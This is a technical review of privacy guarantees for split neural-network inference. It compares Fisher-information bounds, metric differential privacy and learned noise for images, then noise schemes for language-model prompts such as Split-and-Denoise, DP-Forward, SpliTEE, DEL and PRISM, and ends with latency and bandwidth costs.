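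σ = √(Tr(JᵀJ) / (d · dFIL))

and J changes from picture to picture. If the device recalculates σ every time, the noise level itself reveals something about the picture, as in the Wi-Fi scheme, and the formula for F doesn't count that leak. Repeated messages also add up: 100 messages about the same picture, each with fresh noise, multiply F by 100.

### Strong and weak directions

By adding up the diagonal of F, the older bound ignores how the information is spread over different directions, meaning different patterns of change in the picture. In August 2026, Hwang and colleagues published a bound that treats the directions separately:

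average MSE ≥ (1/d) · Tr((F + K)⁻¹)

In an example with two input directions and an attacker with no prior knowledge (K = 0), the features carry Fisher information of 100 about the first direction and 1 about the second. The older bound is 2/(100 + 1), or about 0.02. The newer bound averages the inverses of the two values, which gives (1/100 + 1/1)/2 = 0.505. Both bounds are valid, but the older one is about 25 times lower because the first direction dominates the sum in its denominator. The two bounds are equal when the features carry the same Fisher information about every direction.

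The attacker can still recover the first direction with an error of 0.01. Nearly all of the 0.505 comes from the second direction, so the higher figure doesn't make the first any safer. If the first direction separates an empty room from an occupied one, the server can still find out whether someone is at home.

Hwang and colleagues first tested the bound on artificial data with bell-curve inputs and linear encoders, for which they could calculate the best possible attack. That attack's error matched the bound exactly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used two attacks: a search guided by an image diffusion model, and a trained inverter. The bound held in every test. With very little noise (σ = 0.001) and fewer features than pixels, the new bound was much higher than the older one, which stayed near zero.

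For networks with trained weights and a middle or late split, the bound was often far below the attack's error. Either the bound doesn't account for some of the protection that depth provides, or the attack was too weak. The second is plausible because the team ran only the search on these networks, to save time, and in the linear tests the trained inverter had done better than the search whenever there were fewer features than pixels.

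The method also covers devices that add no noise. If the device's layers ignore some direction for every picture, the attacker can only guess that part from prior knowledge, and the error of that guess sets a minimum for the attacker's total error. Few directions are exactly absent, so the strict version of this bound is very loose. Hwang and colleagues instead count a direction as absent if its strength is below 0.0001 times the largest. In their tests, the attacker's error never fell below the bound at this threshold, but it did at 0.01. With such a threshold, the noise-free figure is an estimate rather than a proven minimum, because without noise an attacker could in principle recover a direction that the features carry only faintly.

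Both the older and the newer bound depend on K, which has to be estimated because nobody knows the exact distribution of natural pictures. If the estimate is too small, the bound overstates the minimum error and the guarantee is false. K is hard to estimate because natural pictures fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so Maeng and colleagues smoothed the distribution by adding Gaussian noise to each picture. The bound held when this noise had a standard deviation of 0.25. At 0.01, their estimate of K was too small, and the bound failed once 1/dFIL fell to about 0.001.

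Hwang and colleagues get a better estimate of K from a published diffusion model. The true K can't be below a known mathematical minimum, and their estimate falls below it less often and by less than the older one. However, they also add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pictures, and count failure to reproduce that noise as reconstruction error. An attacker who recovered the clean picture perfectly but none of the noise would have an MSE of 0.01, so a proven minimum MSE below 0.01 doesn't rule out perfect recovery of the picture a user cares about.

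K also applies only to an attacker who knows just the general distribution, so a value of K estimated from CIFAR-10 doesn't apply to an operator who already knows the room a fixed camera watches.

Because MSE can miss what people see, Hwang and colleagues extend their bound to LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their features in another trained network. The LPIPS bound also held in every test, but it was looser and barely changed as the encoder discarded more of the input. For practical use, they suggest comparing the MSE bound with its value when the features reveal nothing. On CIFAR-10, reconstructions showed little of the original when these two values were within about 1% of each other, but on MNIST some digits were still recognisable when the gap was only 0.5%.

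The MNIST result arises because the average picture of a 7 looks much like any particular 7, and the same is true of other digits. Identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits of information, but a server that can do it accurately can always produce a fair likeness of the input image. Hwang and colleagues conclude that when a paper reports both high accuracy and complete protection on such data, the attack it used to test that protection was probably too weak.

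### Privacy that depends on distance

Metric differential privacy keeps the worst-case form of LDP but lets the guarantee weaken as two inputs become less alike. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, replace the fixed factor e^ε with one that grows with the distance d(x, x′) between the inputs:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

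Their example is a phone that reports its owner's location. The owner may not mind revealing that he is in Paris, but may want to hide whether he is at the Moulin Rouge or at his office in the Place d'Italie, about six kilometres away. If ε is 1 per kilometre, an observer who is 50% sure that he is at the Moulin Rouge can become at most 99.8% sure after seeing the phone's message. If ε is 0.1 per kilometre, the limit is 65%, but the standard noise for this guarantee then moves the reported location by 20 kilometres on average. At either setting, it is still easy to tell that he is in Paris and not New York.

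Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also prove that this guarantee limits what an attacker can learn if they already know that the secret lies in some neighbourhood. Whatever else the attacker knows, the message can change the odds between two secrets in that neighbourhood by a factor of at most e^(ε × the neighbourhood's diameter). No comparable limit applies to learning which neighbourhood contains the secret.

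The owner of a phone can understand a distance in kilometres, but pictures have no equally natural distance. Suppose a designer uses the L2 distance between pixel values from 0 to 1. Replacing a face that fills a 10-by-10 patch, with each colour value changing by 0.3, moves a 32-by-32 picture by 5.2. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 moves it by 5.5, so a different person counts as a smaller change than slightly better lighting. At ε = 1 per unit of distance, neither change has much protection.

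A designer could instead measure the distance between features. This is easy to guarantee, because noise with a density proportional to e^(−ε‖t‖) satisfies the definition for feature distance without any clipping. But the features of a network that detects people should change sharply when someone enters the room, so the guarantee is weakest at hiding that person's presence. Feature distances may also mean little to a person, and a designer has to run experiments to find out what the guarantee protects.

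If the privacy guarantee is based on pixel distance but the noise is added to features, the designer must know how much the device's layers can increase the distance between two pictures. That requires a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the problem that clipping avoids. Hwang and colleagues give this difficulty as their second objection to metric differential privacy.

### Measuring the stretch around one picture

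A network may stretch distances much less around an ordinary picture than in its worst case. Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2023), in *Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release*, base the noise on this local stretch. They adapt Propose-Test-Release, a 2009 method that fixes the noise in advance and then tests privately whether it is enough. If the device instead scaled the noise directly to the stretch around the user's picture, the noise level would reveal something about the picture.

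The device first compresses the picture into an embedding, a short list of numbers from a network meant to place similar-looking pictures close together. The embedding has eight numbers for digits and ten for faces. The guarantee covers any two pictures whose embeddings are at most R apart. Before deployment, the designer proposes a limit Δ on the local stretch, equal to the average local stretch over the training pictures plus three standard deviations.

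For each picture, the device searches for the largest neighbourhood of the embedding in which the stretch stays below Δ. It then adds Laplace noise to half that neighbourhood's radius. If the result is below R · ln(1/δ)/ε, the device does not send the features. Otherwise, it sends them with Laplace noise scaled to Δ. The test and the noise each use a budget of ε, so the proven guarantee is 2ε with a slack of δ/2.

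Accuracy is much higher than with standard LDP. On MNIST, Singh and colleagues report 51.4% at ε = 1 and 89.1% at ε = 5, compared with 10.8% and 19.3% for LDP noise on the embedding. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their guarantee covers only pairs of digits within R of each other, while LDP covers every pair.

Their δ of 0.05 is also very large. If the stretch around a picture exceeds Δ, the test can still pass 2.5% of the time, and the device then sends features with too little noise. A camera watching such a scene at one frame a second could do this about 2,160 times a day. A smaller δ makes the test harder to pass. At ε = 1, for the device to have an even chance of sending the features, the stretch has to stay below Δ out to about 6R when δ = 0.05 and about 23R when δ = 0.00001, which is hardly local. Singh and colleagues don't report how often the device refused.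 They expect refusals mainly for unusual pictures, which the server would probably misclassify anyway. But the server can then take a refusal as a sign that the picture is unusual.

R has no natural value either. Singh and colleagues chose it based on how far apart similar-looking pictures lay in the embedding space, using 0.5 for digits and 0.1 for faces. With R = 0.1, a trained inverter's reconstructions of faces had an SSIM of 0.481 at ε = 1 and 0.519 at ε = 10. Since raising ε tenfold made so little difference, most of the protection probably came from compressing each face to ten numbers. The compression also reduced accuracy more than the noise did at most settings. Without noise, accuracy on the face task was 89% from the images and about 73% from the embeddings.

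The method works only for networks built with ReLU. It took about 2 seconds per digit and 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor, and the time grows exponentially with the length of the embedding.

### Learned noise and average leakage

An older approach trains the noise itself and measures privacy by mutual information, the average number of bits that a message reveals about the input. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020), in *Shredder*, leave the network's weights unchanged and learn one noise value nᵢ for each feature by minimising

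classification error − α · Σ|nᵢ|

Training makes the noise as large as it can without making the server's answers too inaccurate, and α sets the balance between noise and accuracy. The designer collects 20 noise patterns this way. For each, the device stores the scale of a matching Laplace distribution and the order of the values from largest to smallest. To send a message, the device picks a pattern at random, draws new Laplace values and arranges them in the stored order. Across six networks, Shredder reduced mutual information by 74.70% and accuracy by 1.58%.

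But the stored order removes most of the randomness. When a device sorts 1,024 Laplace values, nearly all of them fall close to predictable positions. An attacker who extracts the 20 patterns from a device could try subtracting each pattern's expected values, and the right pattern would remove about 99% of the noise's variance. Mireshghallah and colleagues call their method commensurate with differential privacy because it uses Laplace noise, but they don't clip the features, and differential privacy requires noise that an attacker can't predict.

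Even without this flaw, average leakage can be low when some pictures leak completely. Suppose a typical picture contains 10,000 bits of information, and a device sends nothing about 999 pictures in 1,000 but sends the most unusual one exactly. The average leakage is about 10 bits, a reduction of 99.9%. But if the unusual picture is the only one that shows a wheelchair or a rare skin condition, the person in it has no privacy. Such a device does not satisfy LDP, because the LDP inequality has to hold for every picture, including that one.

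A percentage reduction also doesn't specify which bits remain. If the original features revealed 100 bits, a 75% cut would leave 25, enough to single out one person among 33 million. An absolute limit is more useful. If a message reveals at most 1 bit about which of 1,000 equally likely people is in the picture, then by Fano's inequality the attacker can name the right person at most about 20% of the time. This limit is an average over all 1,000 people, so the attacker could still recognise some of them every time.

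Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, reduce mutual information by removing features instead of adding noise. They point out that many defences train a network to hide a fixed list of attributes, but nobody can list in advance everything a user might consider private. A face image sent to unlock a phone, for example, may also show the owner's mood or make-up. In their method, the device removes whatever the server's first layer doesn't use. If that layer combines 1,024 features into 64 numbers, the device can delete at least 960 directions in the feature space without changing the answer. It can also delete directions that have a small effect, with some loss of accuracy.

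This improvement takes little extra work and reduces the data to send. But the proof that it removes the most information for a given change in the layer's output assumes that the features are independent and follow a bell curve. The device also sends the remaining directions without noise, so any private detail that the server's first layer uses stays fully exposed.

### What each guarantee covers

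| Guarantee | Worst case or average | Attacker it covers | What can stay exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LDP with small ε and δ | Worst case, for any two inputs | Anyone, with any prior knowledge | Very little from one message, but repeated messages add up |
| Fisher-information bound | Average over inputs | Anyone who knows only the general distribution of inputs | Particular pictures, yes-or-no facts, and which of a few known pictures the device sent |
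| Spectrum-aware bound | Average over inputs | Anyone who knows only the general distribution of inputs | The same secrets, above all those in strong directions |
| Metric differential privacy | Worst case, but weaker as distance grows | Anyone, with any prior knowledge | Any fact that moves the input far in the chosen distance |
| Local smoothness with radius R | Worst case within R, apart from the slack δ | Anyone, with any prior knowledge | Any fact that moves the embedding by more than R |
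| Limit on mutual information | Average over inputs | Anyone who knows only the general distribution, if the estimate is correct | Unusual inputs, and secrets that take only a few bits |

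## Does the approach work for prompts sent to language models?

A language model's first layer looks up each token's vector, or embedding, in a table. A phone can do this even for a very large model, so many designs for text split the network after this layer. But the server has the same table, so it can recover the prompt exactly by matching each vector to its entry. If the phone adds noise to the vectors, the server can still guess each token by finding the nearest vector in the table.

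With text, the designer can also choose which prompts count as neighbouring inputs. A token-level guarantee covers two prompts that differ in one token, while a prompt-level guarantee covers any two prompts, as standard LDP does. The difference between these guarantees grows with prompt length, and most text systems offer only the token-level one.

### Split-and-Denoise

Mai, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Split-and-Denoise*, let the device repair the server's answer after the noise has damaged it. The system works in four steps:

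1. The device looks up the vector for each token.
2. It adds separate noise to each vector, with a density proportional to e^(−η‖t‖), and shrinks any result that is longer than a fixed bound. For vectors of d numbers, the noise has an average length of d/η.
3. The server runs the rest of the model on the noisy vectors and returns a single vector that summarises the text.
4. The device feeds this summary, the noisy vectors and the exact noise it added into a small network, which estimates the summary the server would have produced from clean vectors. A classifier then uses the result.

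The server trains the denoising network beforehand on public text with simulated noise. The device can use the network to repair the summary because it has a record of the noise, which the server lacks. Using that record makes the repaired summary depend on the original text, so the post-processing rule doesn't cover it and it has to stay on the device.

The guarantee is metric differential privacy for each token, with η in place of ε and the distance between two tokens' vectors as the metric. Mai and colleagues used three families of language model, with η from 50 to 500 for BERT, 1 to 100 for GPT-2 and 0.001 to 1 for T5. These values aren't comparable because the models' tables of token vectors have different scales. If every vector in a table were ten times as long, η would have to be a tenth as large to give the same protection.

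The larger values of η provide very little privacy. If two words' vectors are 1 apart, η = 100 allows a noisy output to be up to e^100 times as likely for one word as for the other. With 768 numbers per vector, as in BERT-base, a server that had narrowed a token down to those two words would pick the right one about 96% of the time. The exponents add up across a prompt, so if 20 tokens each differ by 1, the bound is e^2000.

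Mai and colleagues tested the noise with an attack that matches each noisy vector to the nearest token. On BERT, the attack recovered fewer than 1% of tokens at every η up to 500. This is surprising because at η = 500 the nearest token should almost always be the correct one if tokens lie about 1 apart. Either BERT's vectors are much closer together than that, or some detail of the test weakened the attack.

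The tasks were all yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether two questions ask the same thing (QQP), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The table gives accuracy for BERT's base version. The last column shows the approximate accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

| Task | η = 100 | η = 500 | No noise | Always the same answer |
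|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 68.8% | 69.4% | 75.1% | 70% |
| QQP | 66.7% | 68.8% | 72.8% | 63% |
| MRPC | 68.9% | 72.5% | 74.2% | 67% |
| RTE | 59.2% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 50% |

Mai and colleagues report average losses of about 4% to 5% across the three model families. However, the noise-free scores they compare against are low because the team didn't fine-tune the models, and on CoLA the protected system does no better than a fixed answer. Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. On QQP at η = 100, Split-and-Denoise reached 0.675 with BERT, while three earlier noise-based methods scored between 0.51 and 0.54. On MRPC with the smallest GPT-2 at η = 1, Split-and-Denoise had an accuracy of 68.8% but an AUC of only 0.542.

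It is also unclear how much the server contributes. At η = 0.001, the noise added to the smallest T5's 512-number vectors has an average length of 512,000, and the team estimates that almost no information gets through even at η = 0.1. The server is therefore processing almost nothing but noise, so any accuracy above chance must come from the denoising network, which has the original text.

A later test also suggests that the server's work adds little to accuracy. Gu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference*, reran the method at several noise levels. When the nearest-token attack recovered 2% of tokens, accuracy on MRPC was 71.1%. With much weaker noise, the attack recovered 40% of tokens and accuracy was 69.4%. Accuracy should have risen as the noise weakened if the server's work mattered much.

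### Noise on the whole prompt

Split-and-Denoise gives every token its own privacy budget, whereas *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) sets one budget for the whole prompt. The device stacks the token vectors as the rows of a matrix, scales the whole matrix to a fixed length C and adds Gaussian noise to every entry. As with clipping, the sensitivity is 2C, and the guarantee covers any two prompts.

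The paper also presents noise that can be stronger in some rows and columns than in others. The exact privacy condition depends only on where the noise is weakest, so the paper suggests that equal noise everywhere may already be the best general choice.

A prompt-level guarantee requires a great deal of noise at the embedding layer. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, and the device scales the matrix to length 1. Each row then has a length of about 0.1, but at ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the noise added to it has a length of about 28. Du and colleagues report poor results when the device runs only this layer, and they use a token-level guarantee in that case instead.

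Their method works better with a later split. BERT condenses the text into one vector just before its final classifier, so splitting there leaves the device only 768 numbers to protect instead of 76,800, but requires it to run nearly the whole model.

Du and colleagues report that accuracy on three classification tasks almost matched that of unprotected models at a moderate privacy level, and beat DP-SGD, the usual method of private training, by up to 7.7 percentage points. The comparison with DP-SGD assumes that someone shuffles the noisy messages of many users, which strengthens the guarantee for training data roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of users. A single query isn't mixed with other users' messages, so the weaker local ε applies to it.

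The local ε has to be large. Even with ideal features, a device that adds Gaussian noise needs an ε of about 19, at δ = 0.00001, to allow 95% accuracy on two equally common classes.

The noise weakened attacks on queries. It cut the success rate of attacks that recover text from embeddings by up to 88 percentage points, and lowered that of an attack that infers sensitive attributes by about 41 points on average. DP-SGD failed completely against the text-recovery attacks, as expected, because it protects only training data.

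### Why long answers are harder

A classifier needs only a few bits from the prompt, but a model that writes a reply needs far more. Prompt-level LDP limits the information available for writing the reply as strictly as it limits what an attacker can learn. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, any given reply is at most e times as likely after a question about a rash as after a question about income tax, so the server can't write a useful answer to either, however good its model is.

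Errors also build up, because a language model chooses each new token based partly on the ones it has already generated. Mai and colleagues cite this as a reason one denoising network may not be enough for generation. They also tried larger models, including LLaMA and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, and found that accuracy on classification tasks still needed improvement.

### SpliTEE: adding noise and then removing it

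*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by removing the noise before it can affect the answer. The user sends the prompt to an enclave, a protected area of the server's processor that the operator can't look into. The enclave acts as the device. It runs the model but passes most of the large matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), which the operator can watch.

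Suppose the model has to multiply a vector x by a weight matrix W. The enclave adds random noise m to x and sends the sum to the GPU. The GPU returns W(x + m), and the enclave subtracts Wm, which it calculated beforehand:

W(x + m) − Wm = Wx

This method works only for linear steps such as matrix multiplication, so the enclave does the rest. The enclave also performs one large multiplication in each layer, because the noise needed for that step would cause large rounding errors. The enclave uses each noise vector only once.

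SpliTEE states its privacy guarantee as Gaussian differential privacy, which has a single parameter, μ. (The paper writes it as ε, but it isn't the ε used so far.) Telling two inputs apart is at least as hard as telling whether a random number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. If the two inputs are equally likely, a guess is right with probability at most Φ(μ/2).

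The enclave adds noise of standard deviation Δ/μ to each token's vector, where Δ is the sensitivity for one token. When two prompts differ in n tokens, the parameters combine to √n · μ. With μ = 1 per token, this gives:

| Tokens that differ | μ for the prompt | Best guess the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 25 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.99997% |
| 400 | 20 | wrong less than once in 10^23 tries |

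The guarantee therefore does almost nothing to hide which of two completely different 400-token prompts the user sent. For a prompt of n tokens, the enclave can instead set μ to 1/√n per token (0.05 for 400 tokens), which brings the prompt's total μ back to 1.

Even that total covers only one multiplication. The main test model, Llama-3.2-3B, has 28 layers, and in each one the enclave sends the GPU three different sets of vectors. If the enclave masks each set once, it adds noise 84 times for the prompt alone, and the parameter for 400 tokens rises from 20 to about 183. Generating the reply adds more. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that they leave these repetitions out because counting them would require overwhelming noise. The token-level figure also assumes that changing one word changes only one vector, but after the first attention step, the change also affects the vectors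 of the words after it.

The team relies instead on a reconstruction attack, in which they trained a language model to turn the first layer's inputs back into prompts. Without noise, the reconstructions had a semantic similarity of about 80% to the originals. With μ = 1 per token, this fell to about 5%, and the reconstructions shared fewer words with the originals than unrelated prompts share with each other. The attack still failed at μ = 1,000 but succeeded at 2,500.

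The attack failed at μ = 1,000 more because it was weak than because the noise was strong. The vectors entering the first layer's multiplications are rescaled table entries, so an attacker can match each one to the nearest of the model's 128,256 tokens. If different tokens' vectors are roughly unrelated and the rescaling weights are similar in size, two tokens lie about a tenth of Δ apart. At μ = 1,000, that distance is about 95 standard deviations of the noise, so simple matching would recover nearly every word.

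By the same estimate, two tokens are only a tenth of a standard deviation apart at μ = 1. That is too close to match words one by one, so the noise may well prevent word-for-word recovery. But an operator trying to tell which of two known 400-token documents the user submitted could guess right about 83% of the time from the first multiplication alone, and later multiplications would improve those odds.

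Running everything in the enclave took about 14 times as long as running everything on the GPU, while SpliTEE took about 8.4 times as long. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, generating 800 tokens took 83 seconds in the enclave alone and 36 seconds with SpliTEE.

The answers change only through rounding. When the noise is much larger than x, the computer loses some of x's digits in the subtraction. The team compared 200-token replies from Llama with and without the protection, always choosing the most probable next token. With μ = 1 per token, 84% of the replies were identical, and with μ = 10 all were. With μ = 1/√n, only 10% were identical, though the average semantic similarity was still 95.6%.

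The closest alternative is Slalom, a 2019 system that hides the same vectors with uniformly random numbers, so the GPU gets no information about their values. Slalom first has to round the model's numbers to integers. In this test, none of its replies matched exactly, and their similarity was 93.1%. SpliTEE was faster and more accurate, but it does not keep the vectors completely secret.

### Making the message smaller

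In February 2026, Gu and colleagues argued that Split-and-Denoise suits fairly simple classification tasks but not text generation. They also objected that it sends too much data, more than 16 megabytes for a 1,024-token prompt to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They criticised InferDPT too, which replaces words in the prompt at random and has a small model on the device turn the server's output into a final answer. InferDPT scored about the same as the small model alone. They attributed this to the small model's instructions, which include the original prompt and so let it ignore the server's output.

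The DEL system first compresses each token's 4,096 numbers to 128, then replaces each of those with a randomly chosen level. In the one-bit version, the device sends either A or −A for a number v, choosing A with probability (A + v)/(2A). The average is v, but when A is much larger than v, the two choices are almost equally likely. At one bit per number, a 1,024-token prompt shrinks to about 16 kilobytes. The server puts a "soft prompt", a list of trained vectors, in front of the noisy vectors. This helps the model handle the noise, so the device needs no denoising network.

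To compare systems, Gu and colleagues adjusted the noise until the nearest-token attack recovered a chosen share of the tokens. They then had the models continue passages from Wikipedia and scored how close each continuation was in meaning to the real text, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Tokens recovered by the attack | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.562 | 0.690 |
| 10% | 0.720 | 0.781 |
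| 20% | 0.783 | 0.800 |
| No protection | 0.773 | 0.774 |

The protected models probably score higher in the third row because the team trained the soft prompts on text from the same collection. With soft prompts trained on general web text, the scores at 20% were 0.756 and 0.768. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model alone scored 0.772, so a user whose device can run such a model would gain little from the server.

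DEL's formal guarantee is extremely weak. The experiments that state a privacy parameter use μ between 20 and 60 per token, and the table above shows what μ = 20 allows. For a 400-token prompt, a μ of 52 per token becomes 1,040 for the whole prompt. More noise quickly ruins the output. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rises from 17 at μ = 52 to 196 at μ = 20.

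DEL's privacy therefore depends on the attack used to test it, and that attack considers each token separately. Gu and colleagues also tried an attack that guesses each word from the noisy words around it, but it did worse. Neither attack combines a token's noisy vector with its context, although Fan and Wang's ActInv shows how much an attacker can gain by searching for all the tokens at once. If the server's model can write a sensible continuation of a paragraph about a Tang-dynasty poet, it has also evidently extracted the paragraph's subject, even if an attacker can name only a fifth of the words.

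### Protecting only the sensitive words

Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRISM* that systems such as Split-and-Denoise and DP-Forward needlessly add noise to harmless words. A question about the capital of France, for example, needs no protection, and adding noise to every word of a prompt tends to produce a vague or evasive reply.

PRISM scans each prompt on the device for names, places, dates, sums of money and similar items, and checks for signs that the prompt is personal, such as the word "I". It then chooses one of three routes. One sends low-risk prompts to the cloud unchanged, and another sends high-risk prompts, such as a question about the user's own bipolar disorder, to a small model on the device.

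For prompts in between, the device applies randomized response to each sensitive item, first to its category and then to its value. In the paper's example, a prompt about planning a trip to New York with a friend called Alice becomes one about a trip to "Bibury Town" with a friend called "Monday". The cloud model writes an outline from the altered prompt, and the small model uses that outline and the original prompt to write the answer.

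The team tested 160 prompts about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge, with GPT-4o grading the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Quality | Time | Energy used by the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud only, no protection | 8.14 | 5.1 s | 296 J |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.9 s | 687 J |
| Noise on sensitive items only | 5.94 | 21.2 s | 1,771 J |
| Noise on every token | 5.72 | 20.6 s | 1,708 J |
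| Device only | 5.09 | 17.8 s | 1,574 J |

These averages make the privacy method look better than it is, because they include prompts that PRISM sent to the cloud without protection. A quarter of the test prompts were general-knowledge questions chosen as non-sensitive. PRISM's quality changed little as ε varied from 0.01 to 100, which suggests that the routing and the small model affect quality more than the noise does.

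The proof covers one detected item at a time, so a prompt with five items at ε = 1 each has a total ε of 5. It doesn't cover the choice of route, which depends on the private text, or any item the scanner misses. The other words reach the cloud as the user typed them. Zhan and colleagues explain why that is risky. If one record says that a person whose name is hidden walks a black dog after dinner, and another mentions the owner of the black dog, a reader can link the two. PRISM would replace the name, but a scanner that looks for names, places and dates would leave the black dog in both records.

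## What does the protection cost in time, and how are privacy and latency linked?

Adding noise takes a device very little time. Privacy affects speed mainly through the choice of split point and the amount of data the device has to send. The total time to answer a query is

T = device computation + data sent / bandwidth + server computation

Wang and colleagues use this formula in CIS, adding a small term for returning the answer. They estimate each layer's computing time by dividing its number of arithmetic operations by the processor's speed. The formula omits the fixed delay of a network round trip, which can make up most of the total time when the message is small.

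It also has no term for the noise, which is reasonable because adding noise usually takes little time. A layer that turns 64 grids of 32 by 32 into 64 new ones with 3-by-3 filters takes about 76 million operations by the CIS paper's counting rule. If each random draw takes 20 operations, noise for all 65,536 outputs adds 1.3 million. A secure generator producing 100 megabytes a second would supply the random bits in under 3 milliseconds. Adding noise becomes slow only when the device has to check each picture first, as in the method of Singh and colleagues, which takes 2 seconds or more per picture.

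### How much data the device sends

If the device sends those 65,536 features as 32-bit numbers, the message takes up 262,144 bytes. That is 85 times as much as the raw colour picture, which needs one byte for each of its 3,072 numbers. At 4 megabits per second (Mbit/s), the features take 0.52 seconds to send and the picture takes 0.006 seconds.

The table gives sending times in milliseconds at the four speeds used in the CIS tests.

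| Message | 0.15 Mbit/s | 1.3 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s | 15 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 32 × 32 picture | 164 | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| 65,536 features, 32 bits each | 13,981 | 1,613 | 524 | 140 |
| 65,536 features, 2 bits each | 874 | 101 | 33 | 9 |
| 1,024 features, 32 bits each | 218 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| 1,024 features, 2 bits each | 14 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A split is more likely to save bandwidth when the pictures are larger. A 224-by-224 colour picture is 150,528 bytes, and the last grids in VGG-11, an image-classification network, hold 25,088 features, or 100,352 bytes at 32 bits each. Sending the features instead of the raw picture therefore saves a third of the bytes, but ordinary photo compression would probably save much more.

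Sending fewer features helps both privacy and speed. If the device clips the whole feature list to a fixed L2 norm, going from 65,536 features to 1,024 cuts the data by a factor of 64 and the length of the noise vector by a factor of 8. The device must still send enough information for the server to answer correctly.

With Gaussian noise, repeating a query wastes time, because 100 messages about the same picture, each with ten times the usual noise, give the same accuracy and privacy as one ordinary message but take 100 times as long to send. If a camera has a fixed daily privacy budget, sending fewer frames reduces both the data sent and the noise each frame needs, but the server may detect a fall later.

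### Why noisy features compress badly

Clean features often compress well because ReLU turns many of them into zeros. Suppose 80% are zero and the rest are spread evenly over 256 levels. If the features are independent, their entropy, the lowest average number of bits that lossless compression can reach, is about 2.3 bits per feature. All 65,536 features would fit into about 19 kilobytes.

Now add Laplace noise of the strength Arden used on MNIST, with a scale b of about 2.7 times the largest feature, and round to the same steps as before. For a step of width s, the entropy of the noise is about

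log₂(2e · b / s)

where e is 2.718. This comes to 11.9 bits per feature. Adding an independent feature to the noise can't lower the entropy, so the message needs at least 97 kilobytes, about five times as much as the clean features. Almost all of those bits describe the noise.

The server doesn't need such a precise record of the noise, so the device can round more coarsely. With steps as wide as the noise's standard deviation, each feature needs about 2 bits and the message shrinks to about 16 kilobytes. Rounding raises the variance of the noise by only about 8%, and because it is post-processing, it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The message is still about five times the size of the raw picture.

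If a device compresses its features by dropping zeros before it adds noise, or sends more features for complicated pictures, the length of the message depends on the private input. Encrypting the connection doesn't hide that length, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it unless the designer has counted it as part of the message. Compressing after adding the noise avoids this leak because the length then depends only on the noisy values.

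### Choosing the fastest split

CIS calculates the total time for a split after each layer and picks the fastest split. It repeats the search as the bandwidth changes. The choice depends on the network connection, not the picture, so it reveals nothing about the picture.

Wang and colleagues tested CIS on a Jetson Nano, a small computer with its own graphics processor, connected by Wi-Fi to a server with a much faster graphics processor. Using three image networks, they compared CIS with running everything on the device, sending everything to the server, and Neurosurgeon, an earlier system that also searches for a fast split.

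At 0.15 Mbit/s, sending raw pictures to the server was slower than running everything on the device. CIS was 1.15 to 1.65 times as fast as the device alone, and Neurosurgeon was 0.88 to 1.34 times as fast. At 4 Mbit/s, CIS reached 13.56 times the device's speed, compared with 10.06 for Neurosurgeon and 7.12 for sending raw pictures. At 15 Mbit/s, sending raw pictures was usually fastest, reaching 17.89 times the device's speed on MobileNet, a network designed for phones. CIS was still slightly faster only on AlexNet, an older and shallower network.

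CIS can't match the speed of server-only inference on a fast connection because its search starts at the first layer, which excludes uploading the raw picture. If that option were included, CIS would often choose it because it would be the fastest, even though it would also be the least private.

The CIS paper says that its choice of split point takes privacy into account, but the algorithm minimises only time. A faster connection reduces the time needed to leave work to the server, which favours early splits, whose features are the easiest to turn back into pictures. CIS's noise is too weak to justify its stated ε, so its users depend partly on the depth of the split for protection. With correctly scaled noise, the guarantee would be the same at every split, but the server's accuracy would vary, and the algorithm doesn't account for that either. A designer could instead fix ε, discard the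 splits where accuracy is too low, and choose the fastest of the rest.

### Arden on a phone

Wang and colleagues measured Arden on a Huawei Honor 8, with a laptop on the same wireless network acting as the cloud. The phone processed, one after another, 100 pictures of house numbers. Arden's figures include sending the features and waiting for the answers, while the other three neural networks ran entirely on the phone. They estimated energy use from published statistics.

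| | Time | Memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 3,267 ms | 0.56 MB | 1.29 J |
| MobileNet | 4,106 ms | 3.34 MB | 2.82 J |
| Conv-Middle | 7,386 ms | 5.86 MB | 5.07 J |
| GoogLeNet | 36,251 ms | 53.12 MB | 24.87 J |

Splitting the work took less than half as long as running Conv-Middle, the network that Arden's server uses for house numbers, on the phone. Arden's advantage over MobileNet was smaller. It took 20% less time and used 54% less energy, but MobileNet sends nothing to a server and so needs no noise.

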